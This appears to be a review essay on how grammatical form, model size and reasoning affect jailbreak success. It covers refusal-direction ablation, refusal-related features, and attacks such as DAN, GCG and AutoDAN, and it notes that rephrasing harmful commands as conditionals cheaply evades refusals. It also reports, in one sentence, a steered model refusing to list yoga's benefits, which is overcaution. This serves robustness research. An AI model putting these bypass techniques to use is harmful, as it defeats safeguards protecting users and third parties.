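Klerings and colleagues investigated this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of a request to get one list, h, for each layer. They then calculated the average h for harmful requests (μ_harmful) and for harmless requests on similar topics (μ_benign), and gave each new request a score:

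s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The probe classified a request as harmful if its score, averaged over all layers, was zero or higher.

The researchers trained the probe only on commands, then tested it on new requests. Its accuracy was about 70% for commands and about the same for the other seven forms, but the attack success rate varied widely between forms. The researchers conclude that the model's representation of harm persists when the grammar changes, so something else must be interfering with the refusal.

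Other work makes this plausible. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one internal signal for harmfulness and another for refusal. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal, a model would say that a harmless instruction could cause harm. When they strengthened the refusal signal, the model tended to refuse the instruction but still said that it was harmless. They report that the harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model answered still looked harmful at the last token of the instruction.

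But an accuracy of 70% is weak evidence that harm detection is intact, because guessing would achieve 50%. The models' refusals separate harmful commands from harmless ones more accurately than the probe does. Gemma-2 9B refused 90% of the harmful commands and 10% of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 90%. By the same measure, Apertus 8B achieved 87% and Qwen-2.5 7B achieved 82%. The probe therefore misses some of the information that the models use, and that information could be weaker in other grammatical forms.

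A side experiment by Klerings and colleagues points the same way. They tested models with circuit breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's internal state when the model represents something harmful. If the models represented harm the same way in every grammatical form, the defence should have worked the same way in all of them. It worked as intended on harmful commands, but the models mostly gave ordinary refusals to the other forms. The researchers take this as a hint that models process different forms along different internal pathways.

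Jailbreaks differ in whether they affect the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) describes three patterns. A role-play prompt called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both signals. An automated rewriting method called PAIR weakened the harm signal but activated the refusal signal. The probe results for grammatical form resemble the DAN pattern.

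### The refusal direction

The next step in the argument depends on a discovery about how models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's average activation on harmful instructions with its average activation on harmless ones:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They calculated r at many points in each model and kept the version that had the most influence on refusals. This is the refusal direction. The strength of the refusal signal at any moment is the projection of the current activation x onto it:

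R = x · r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. When the researchers removed this component from every activation, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them. When they added r instead, models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers found such a direction in all thirteen chat models they examined, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting it gave an attack success rate of 79% on Qwen 7B and 78% on Qwen 72B, so the larger model was no more resistant. On Llama-2, the success rate fell from 23% at 7B to 4% at 70B with the default safety instructions, and from 80% to 63% without them. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it is not a syntax-level jailbreak. But it does suggest that a large model's refusals can depend on a signal as simple as the one in a small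 model, and grammar might weaken that signal at any size.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining one that is too vague to answer. But strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. R is therefore still a reasonable measure of how close a model is to refusing a harmful request.

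### The imperative feature

If R triggers the refusal, we still need to know what raises R. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, describe refusal in three stages. Early layers evaluate the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers read it and produce the refusal. They studied the early stage with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of active "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

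Their method scores each feature by how much a slight increase in it would raise the refusal signal:

score_i = d_i · ∇R

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and ∇R, the gradient of R, is the direction in which changing the early activation raises R fastest. Lee, Breck and Arditi tried this on three borderline but harmless requests. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the highest-scoring feature was one for sexual content, and amplifying it made the model refuse. They call the study preliminary because they wrote the three prompts by hand and chose the layer arbitrarily.

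Klerings and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2 2B, using harmful conditional requests that the model had answered. These were useful because the model was close to refusing them. For each of the first five layers, the researchers kept the 50 highest-scoring features that were more active in commands than in conditional sentences. They then read the features' automatically generated descriptions and picked the features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing. The most effective feature was described as "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

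The model had previously answered 97 harmful requests across the seven non-imperative forms. When the researchers amplified this feature while the model read those requests, it refused all of them. Amplifying three randomly chosen features by the same factor made the model refuse 18% of them on average. The researchers also found instruction-related features in two larger models, with similar results.

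| Model | Harmful requests newly refused after amplifying | Harmless requests newly refused after amplifying | Harmful commands answered after suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 97% | 58% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 44% | 3% |

Amplifying the feature almost always restored refusal, but suppressing it in a harmful command rarely produced a harmful answer. In Gemma-2 2B, suppression ended the refusal in 23% of cases, but many of the answers were harmless. For example, when asked to argue for something monstrous, the model wrote a lament about it.

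This asymmetry makes sense if the model adds up several signals and refuses when the total is high enough:

refuse if H + G > T

Suppose a model refuses a request when H + G exceeds T, where H is the evidence of harm, G is the contribution of grammatical form and T is the threshold. In this example T is 10, and G is 3 for a command and 0 for a conditional. The model refuses a request with H = 8 when it is phrased as a command (8 + 3 = 11) but answers it when it is phrased as a conditional (8 + 0 = 8). Amplifying the imperative feature in the conditional version pushes the total back over the threshold. The model refuses a request with H = 12 in any form, so suppressing the feature makes no difference. It answers an everyday command with H = 0 because the total of 3 is below the threshold.

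The other results are consistent with this. Amplification made the model refuse only about half of the harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones but presumably have a lower H. In a control test, three models refused almost none of 60 everyday commands. Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a "soft AND-gate", meaning the model tends to refuse when a request is both harmful and a command.

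They go too far, however, in concluding that syntax is a "necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". If imperative form were necessary, Gemma-2 2B would have answered nearly every conditional request, but it gave harmful answers to only 24 of the 100. Suppressing this one feature produced 8 harmful answers, about a third as many as rewriting the commands as conditionals. The researchers report no suppression results for random features, though, so some of those 8 answers might have appeared whichever feature they suppressed.

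Amplification is also a somewhat artificial test. The researchers selected the feature for its influence on R and then raised it beyond its normal range, while the random features had no such advantage. A comparison with equally influential features unrelated to grammar would have been more informative. The experiment establishes that the feature can cause refusals, but not that a lack of it is the main reason the model answers conditional requests.

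The feature also probably does not represent grammatical mood alone. Nine features passed the researchers' tests on Gemma-2 2B, and two of them respond to phrases beginning with "how to", which are typical of questions. Amplifying either of these two restored refusal in more than 90% of cases. Gemma-2 2B also gave harmful answers to only 2 of the 100 declarative requests ("I would like to know how to..."), even though these are not commands. The signal may instead reflect how openly the user asks for instructions, which depends partly on meaning. In that case, a larger model might learn to recognise the same request when it is phrased as a conditional, and this mechanism would not rule out a benefit from size.

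### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the post-training data. They examined the full post-training datasets of three open model families and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. The table gives the share of commands at each stage.

| Family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
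|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | No separate stage |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

The prompts were even more uniform in voice, with 96% to 97% in the active.

Such data could teach a model to refuse requests based on their grammatical form. If nearly every harmful request in training is a command, the rule "refuse harmful commands" fits the examples as well as the rule "refuse harmful requests". The data contains few cases where the two rules give different results, so training does not favour the broader one. The same is true for a larger model trained on the same examples, which is the strongest theoretical reason to expect that size will not help.

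The counts fit that account less well than they seem to. The relevant examples are those that teach refusal, and in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 these safety examples are more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data. Suppose a training set has 730 commands and 270 questions, and that 100 of these prompts concern safety, half of them commands and half questions. Safety examples then make up 7% of the commands (50 of 730) but 19% of the questions (50 of 270). A model that linked form to refusal on this basis would refuse questions more readily, which is the opposite of what Klerings and colleagues observed.

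The researchers reply that the bias in the rest of the data outweighs the balance in the safety examples. But the rest of the data consists mostly of harmless commands that the model should obey, which ought to make it more willing to follow commands of any kind. They suggest this effect themselves elsewhere, to explain why harmful commands became the most successful form of attack after they retrained a model on refusals in varied forms.

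A shortage of examples in particular forms is a better explanation than the overall share of commands. The classification has only two categories, so it does not show how many refusals respond to a conditional or nominalised request. If very few do, models have had little chance to learn to refuse requests in those forms, and it would be unsurprising that the conditional is the worst form in all sixteen models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave essentially the same explanation for the past tense.

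The timing also points to post-training. In the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models, differences between grammatical forms were already present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages narrowed them for some forms and widened them for others. Retraining provides more direct evidence than the timing or the counts, because training an 8B model on varied refusals removed most of the gap. Klerings and colleagues ran that experiment at only one size, so a larger model might need fewer varied examples to learn the broader rule.

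## The case that larger models resist better

The view that size does not help rests on skewed training data, which ties answers or refusals to certain kinds of sentence. It is possible to accept that the data is skewed and still expect larger models to resist rewording better, because a model that understands a request well has less need of clues from its grammar. The argument has three steps:

1. Larger models represent the meaning of a request more independently of its wording.
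2. A refusal learned on one wording should therefore carry over to other wordings with the same meaning.
3. Changes in surface form should therefore make less difference as models grow.

Under the threshold model of refusal (refuse if H + G > T), a larger model might better understand what the answer would make possible and so register more evidence of harm, H, in the same request. If H alone exceeded the threshold, T, the model would refuse the request in any grammatical form, even if training had left it with the same bias towards commands.

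Researchers have tested the first step many times, though almost always on harmless questions. There is much less evidence on the second. Klerings and colleagues measured the third. The gap did not grow in five of their eight families, but the result was inconclusive, so the earlier steps are worth examining separately.

### Whether larger models depend less on wording

Shaib and colleagues found that accuracy on paraphrased facts rose with model size. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports that sensitivity to the prompt falls systematically as models in a series get larger. Instruction-tuned models were also less sensitive than base models, and adding a single worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially.

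In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models. Individual answers became steadier as Qwen-3 models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although some instability remained. Larger size did less to protect average accuracy from rewording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 0.6B model's score fell from 62.7% with the original wording to an average of 58.3% across all wordings. The 32B model's score fell slightly more, from 94.2% to 88.9%.

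Some of that loss may be due to faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning for 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they examined, so a few per cent may have asked a different question, and even a perfect model would lose marks on those.

The trend also has clear exceptions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B Llama-2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70B one. The 70B model's scores on its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Its higher average score may partly explain the wider spread, since its accuracy had further to fall.

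Tests with images give mixed results too. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), changes in prompt format moved accuracy by 7.1 points for a 7B Qwen2.5 model and 2.6 points for the 32B version. For Gemma-3, they moved accuracy by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.9 points for the 27B version.

Accuracy is only an indirect sign of how a model represents meaning. Yuan and Su (2026) examined the representations directly in *Beyond Language*. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as proportion and cause, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They then measured how much a model's internal states grouped by concept and by form.

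The correlation with concept rose from 0.100 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, to 0.200 in Mistral-7B. The correlation with form was between 0.43 and 0.53 in all five models. Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in training as well as size, and the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, had a lower concept correlation than Mistral-7B. The only two models from the same family are Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. From the smaller to the larger, the concept correlation rose from 0.126 to 0.150 and the form correlation fell from 0.501 to 0.485. This fits the first step, but the change is small, and the form correlation at 7B is still about three times the concept correlation.

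A command and a question in English are much closer than prose and code, so these figures probably overstate how much form matters in an ordinary rewording. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) tests a milder change of form, using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A model that represents meaning well should represent a sentence and its paraphrase as more alike than two unrelated sentences. By 27 billion parameters, this difference in similarity was almost the same for English and both Serbian scripts, at about 0.28 to 0.29.

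However, paraphrases became slightly less alike as the models grew. The difference widened because the similarity of unrelated sentences fell more. The paper suggests that larger models are better at recognising the same content and also more sensitive to exact word choice. If so, the first step is only half right, because a larger model would represent both harm and wording more clearly, and refusal training could attach to either.

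### An earlier case: shortcuts in language inference

The second step assumes that a model with understanding will use it. In one well-known case, models did not. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using syntactic shortcuts to solve natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The broadest shortcut is to assume that a second sentence follows from a first if the first contains all its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The other two shortcuts are narrower versions. One requires the second sentence to be an unbroken stretch of the first, and the other requires it to be a complete grammatical unit within the first. In MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the broadest shortcut and only 261 contradicted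 it.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They trained four models on MNLI, including Google's BERT, then one of the best available. All four were nearly perfect where the shortcuts worked but mostly scored below 10% where they failed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

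BERT's errors are the most relevant to refusals. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, even though earlier research had shown that it could handle grammatical tasks that require telling the two apart. It evidently had the ability, but its training on MNLI had done little to make it apply that ability. A language model could likewise represent harm accurately and still base its refusals partly on whether the request is a command.

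The same study also partly supports the opposite view. A model called SPINN, whose input included each sentence's grammatical structure, did better than two of the other models on some of the difficult pairs after training on the same data. A model equipped to use the few exceptions in MNLI could therefore learn something from them. If a larger model is similarly better equipped, it might learn a broad rule for refusal from a few harmful questions and conditionals. McCoy and colleagues also reduced the errors by adding HANS-like examples to the training data, much as varied refusals later reduced the gap between grammatical forms.

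Results for later models do not show that size solved the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the far larger GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after training on MNLI. Some later tests also changed the method. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports testing a model with 530 billion parameters by putting examples from HANS's training set into the prompt. Those examples can include the exceptions that are rare in MNLI, so a score from such a test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

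These models are several generations old, and most were trained for the task on one narrow dataset. HANS is still a useful example of a model failing to use information it has learned, but its scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Robustness to attack at different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the link between size and robustness much more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), using attacks instead of paraphrases. They mainly used models from the Pythia family, which has ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The smallest Pythia model has 7.6 million parameters once adapted for classification. They also used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

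The researchers trained these models to classify text, which makes an error easy to identify. The six tasks were to:

- recognise spam emails
- tell positive film reviews from negative ones
- pick the more helpful of two replies by an AI assistant
- pick the more harmless of two replies
- check whether two passwords match
- decide which of two words is longer.

A seventh test measured whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT.

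All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the prompt. One picks the tokens at random and keeps trying. GCG uses the model's gradients to find tokens that push it towards an error, and BEAST builds a string one token at a time, keeping the most promising versions. The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong once the string is added.

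Without safety training, larger models were often more robust, but not consistently. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference in the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

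The StrongREJECT results are closest to a real jailbreak, and in them the Qwen2.5 models became more robust with every increase in size. The researchers believe this is because the chat models had safety training and larger models learn more from each example of it. They attacked only requests that a model had already refused. Without any attack, the 0.5B model refused just 56% of requests and the 14B model refused 98%, so the attack results understate the 0.5B model's overall disadvantage.

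Howe and colleagues studied safety training directly by using adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of successful attacks against it. In each round, they added 200 attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round takes more in a larger model. The larger models kept any advantage they had at the start but did not extend it.

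This supports the idea behind the second step, that larger models learn more from limited safety data. A better test of that step is whether the training protects against attacks it did not include. Howe and colleagues tried several combinations of training and test attacks, mainly on Pythia models.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end of the prompt | BEAST, at the end | All sizes gained protection, with no advantage for larger models |
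| Random tokens, at the end | GCG, at the end | Smaller models gained more |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through | Larger models gained more |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the start | No size gained reliable protection |

Larger models did better when the string moved a short distance from its position in training, but not when it moved to the start of the prompt. It is unknown whether changing a command to a conditional request is a similarly small shift or a large one, though the Klerings results suggest that it is large for many models.

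### The slope argument

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more as both spend more on computing. They calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against a single input, and plotted it against the computation spent on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the relationship for each model size is roughly a straight line. In symbols,

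A = c × Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, s is the slope of the line and c depends on the size of the model. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to double its own to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every Pythia size on the spam task.

If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's resources would multiply the resources an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by only √2, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled its resources would then succeed more than 2% of the time. To double what the attacker needs, the defender would have to quadruple its own resources.

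Adversarial training can still be worthwhile when the slope is below 1. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation initially succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, such an attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The trend might reverse because larger models have a higher c. In the example, if c is 10 for a small model and the defender uses 400 units of compute, the attacker needs 10 × √400 = 200 units, half as much. If c is 40 for a larger model, the attacker needs 800 units, twice as much. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually take more compute than defence if models keep growing and c keeps rising with size. The projection comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack was new to the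 model.

The argument also transfers poorly to syntax-level jailbreaks. GCG has to search for a new string for each input, so making the search take more compute is a real defence. An attacker who knows that conditionals work can rewrite any request as one with almost no effort. Resistance to such attacks depends mainly on whether the model generalises from its refusal examples to the new form, and none of the attacks in this study reworded anything.

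### The seven-model comparison

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in November 2026. They sent each model 250 prompts, with 50 direct harmful requests and 50 prompts for each of four attacks: role-play, hypothetical framing, instructions to ignore safety rules, and obfuscation (mostly encoding). The table gives the percentage of answers that their main judge rated at least partly harmful and, in the last column, the percentage it rated fully harmful.

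| Model | Size | All prompts | Hypothetical framing | Obfuscation | Fully harmful, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 30.8 | 82 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0 | 94 | 72 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2 | 66 | 62 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3 | 8B | 17.2 | 18 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 18.4 | 26 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 26.0 | 56 | 56 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0 | 32 | 62 | 2.8 |

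The rank correlation between model size and overall jailbreak success rate was −0.64, which means larger models tended to be more robust. The p-value was 0.12, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time if size had no effect. This does not establish that size helps, but seven models are also too few to support Niloy and Rahaman's conclusion that size does not predict robustness. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a study of this size would often miss a real effect.

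The models also come from five developers, so differences in safety training could explain the pattern. Mistral gave at least partly harmful answers to 46% of the direct requests, which suggests that its defences were weak even without a jailbreak.

Another problem is that the judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and the researchers had not validated its ratings against human ones. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did. Even the direction of the correlation depends on which answers count as harmful. Counting only the fully harmful ones gives a correlation of about +0.32, which would make the larger models slightly less robust.

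None of the attacks changed only the grammar. Hypothetical framing is the most similar to a conditional request, and its success rates rank the models in the same order as the overall rates. But its prompts also gave the request a fictional or educational purpose. Obfuscation, which changes the surface form the most, had similar success rates on all seven models.

### Reasoning before answering

More reasoning before an answer might bring the same benefit as size, although the two are different, since the same model can reason more or less. A model that restates a request could recognize an odd conditional as a request it would normally refuse. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made answers to harmless questions more consistent across paraphrases.

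Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to attacks. They note that larger models have brought only limited gains in robustness, and cite an analysis in which models with more pretraining were less resistant to jailbreaks. More reasoning looked more promising than larger models. When the right answer was unambiguous, as in arithmetic with a misleading instruction inserted, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The models also became steadily more robust to a set of 35 known jailbreaks.

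In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when transferred to the lowest level and 19% when transferred to the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested past-tense rewording, which makes theirs the most relevant of the reasoning studies. They combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The success rate reached 25% for past-tense requests and stayed under 5% for the originals, and more reasoning did not clearly reduce the past-tense rate. After reading the answers, they decided not to count this as a failure of robustness, because it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. That concern is reasonable for questions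 that could be about history, but it leaves open whether more reasoning helps against past-tense rewording. They also did not report a test of the rewording without the many-shot examples.

They had a similar result when another model freely rewrote harmful requests, using feedback from failed attempts. The rewriting model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many of its rewrites removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information, so they changed the meaning as well as the form.

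Open models show the same difference between kinds of attack. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B's success at ignoring instructions hidden in a document rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed around 70%. They also found that longer reasoning makes a model less safe if the attacker can read it, because the reasoning may contain harmful details. They did not compare different wordings of the same request.

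*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning improved refusals. The researchers split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through a long text and asked the model to put them together. For OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% with low reasoning effort to 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. An analysis of the reasoning suggested that the model recognised harmful intent more often.

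This study also gives reason to doubt the second step of the argument. The models were good at reassembling harmless requests split in the same way, so they could probably work out what the harmful fragments meant. But they refused split harmful requests far less often than explicit ones. Larger size didn't clearly help either. In the longest texts, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 37–44% of the split requests, depending on how they were split, while the smaller GPT-oss-20b did so for 40–53%.

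Two other papers suggest why extra reasoning helps only sometimes. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models that refuse successfully spend a larger share of their reasoning on safety, but that this share shrinks as attacks become more complex. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the training data, and reports that it helps most in models that are already robust. If the link to training data also holds for grammar, a model trained on few refusals of conditional requests would gain little from reasoning longer about one, and training it on varied refusals would make its reasoning more useful.

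## The case that more capable models can be easier to trick

Understanding requests better can also make a model easier to trick. A disguised harmful request is a threat only if the model understands it. Otherwise, the model will answer a different question or produce nonsense. More capable models understand requests in more kinds of disguise, and each kind is a vulnerability until safety training covers it.

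Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made this argument in *Jailbroken*, where they attributed mismatched generalization to pretraining on more text, and more varied text, than safety training uses. Their main example was base64. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4, had probably learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but their refusal examples were unlikely to include any base64.

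*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues that larger models are better at modelling language and following instructions, so the gap between their capabilities and their safety training widens if that training stays the same. The survey endorses "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

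### Why there might be a hump

A disguised request succeeds if the model understands it and then fails to refuse. In symbols,

ASR = u × (1 − g)

where u is the share of disguised requests that the model understands well enough to answer, and g is the share of those that it refuses. The table works this out for three imaginary models.

| Model | Understands (u) | Refuses what it understands (g) | ASR |
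|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

A weak model cannot understand the disguised request, so the attack fails. A model of middling capability can understand it but has not learned to refuse it, so the attack succeeds. A strong model understands the request and has learned to refuse it. If real models developed in this order, attack success would rise with capability and then fall.

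The hump is a hypothesis, and it depends on when understanding and refusals improve. Success rises with capability as long as u grows by a larger factor than 1 − g shrinks. If refusals never increase enough to offset the growth in u, success keeps rising. If even the weakest model tested understands the disguise, u is close to 100% throughout and success has no initial rise.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because a rise, a fall or a peak can each be read as part of the curve. A more testable prediction is that the peak should occur at more capable models when the disguise is harder.

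### Fifty-nine small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025) provides the broadest evidence that more capable models can be easier to trick. The study covers 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers put 70 harmful questions to each model, both directly and through 11 attacks.

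Model size had almost no overall correlation with the attack success rate (+0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the correlation was stronger for some attacks. It was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves long jailbreak templates in meaningful language, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with an optimised string of tokens. Both correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

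Models trained on more text resisted simple attacks better. The correlation between training tokens and attack success was −0.49 for direct requests and −0.52 for PEZ, which adds an optimised string to the request. The correlation was slightly positive for SimpleAdaptive (+0.15) and for Crescendo (+0.14), a conversation that moves gradually from harmless to harmful.

The results differed more between attacks when models were compared by capability. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests (−0.71) but more to the SimpleAdaptive (+0.55) and Crescendo (+0.54) attacks.

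Some of the weakest models seem to have resisted complex attacks because they could not interpret them. MobiLlama 0.5B was poorly guarded, giving harmful answers to 53% of direct requests, yet AutoDAN never succeeded against it and Crescendo succeeded only 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The model families that resisted complex attacks better than direct requests had the lowest scores, which suggests that they failed to interpret the attacker's request.

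A comparison between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini supports the same explanation. One version can read about 4,000 tokens at a time and the other 128,000. AutoDAN succeeded 17% of the time against the short-context version and 33% against the long-context version. Templates written by people succeeded 16% and 29% of the time. Both versions are the same size, so parameter count cannot explain the difference, but the extra training for long prompts may have changed other things too.

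The correlations are weaker evidence because they pool families with different data and safety training. They also stop at 5 billion parameters, so they may cover only the start of a hump. The researchers ran the same tests on a 14B Qwen3 model, which extends that family's series past this limit.

| Attack | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 36% | 24% | 23% | 20% |
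| AutoDAN | 49% | 70% | 49% | 10% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41% | 60% | 70% | 96% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 44% | 37% | 31% | 34% |

AutoDAN's success rate rises and then falls with model size, as predicted, peaking at 1.7B. SimpleAdaptive's keeps rising, which is consistent with refusals not having caught up by 14B. Of the four attacks, persuasive rewording comes closest to changing only the wording, and it worked slightly less well on the larger models. With only 70 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

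### Peaks at middling sizes

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 46 models, including larger ones. The researchers trained a model to write disguised harmful requests. They then optimised each request against each open model, using that model's internals, and converted the result back into text. In three series, a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable. The table shows the attack success rates before and after optimisation, separated by an arrow.

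| Series | Smallest model | Most vulnerable model | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 14% → 38% | 14B: 16% → 72% | 32B: 10% → 26% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 10% → 28% | 9B: 35% → 72% | 27B: 16% → 45% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B: 6% → 24% | 12B: 22% → 65% | 27B: 12% → 37% |

Other series had no such peak. Success after optimisation rose from 31% on a 1B Llama model to 65% on an 11B one, and from 54% on Vicuna 7B to 63% on Vicuna 33B. Those series might peak at a larger size, or not at all. Qwen2.5's rate dropped to 20% at 1.5B before it rose to its peak.

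Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity affects how well it interprets complex attacks, but they did not test this. The optimised figures are a poor test because the optimiser adds 20 tokens at the start and can replace the words of the request, choosing tokens for their effect on the model rather than their meaning. A peak could therefore mark the size at which the search works best. The researchers also compared their optimisation methods on the 14B Qwen2.5 model, so their settings may suit that model particularly well.

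The unoptimised requests are a better test, because they are in ordinary language and every model received the same ones. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3, they succeeded most often on the same mid-sized models. But in Qwen2.5, the 14B model answered slightly fewer of them than the 7B model (16% against 19%), so most of its peak came from optimisation.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that jailbreak success did not rise with size among the smaller models. With published jailbreak templates, the success rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 71% at 0.5B to 51% at 7B and 13% at 72B. For Llama, it fell from 66% at 1B to 54% at 3B and 17% at 70B. Without results between 7B and 72B, a peak at 14B remains possible, but the hump hypothesis also predicts that the smallest models are relatively safe, and they were the easiest to jailbreak.

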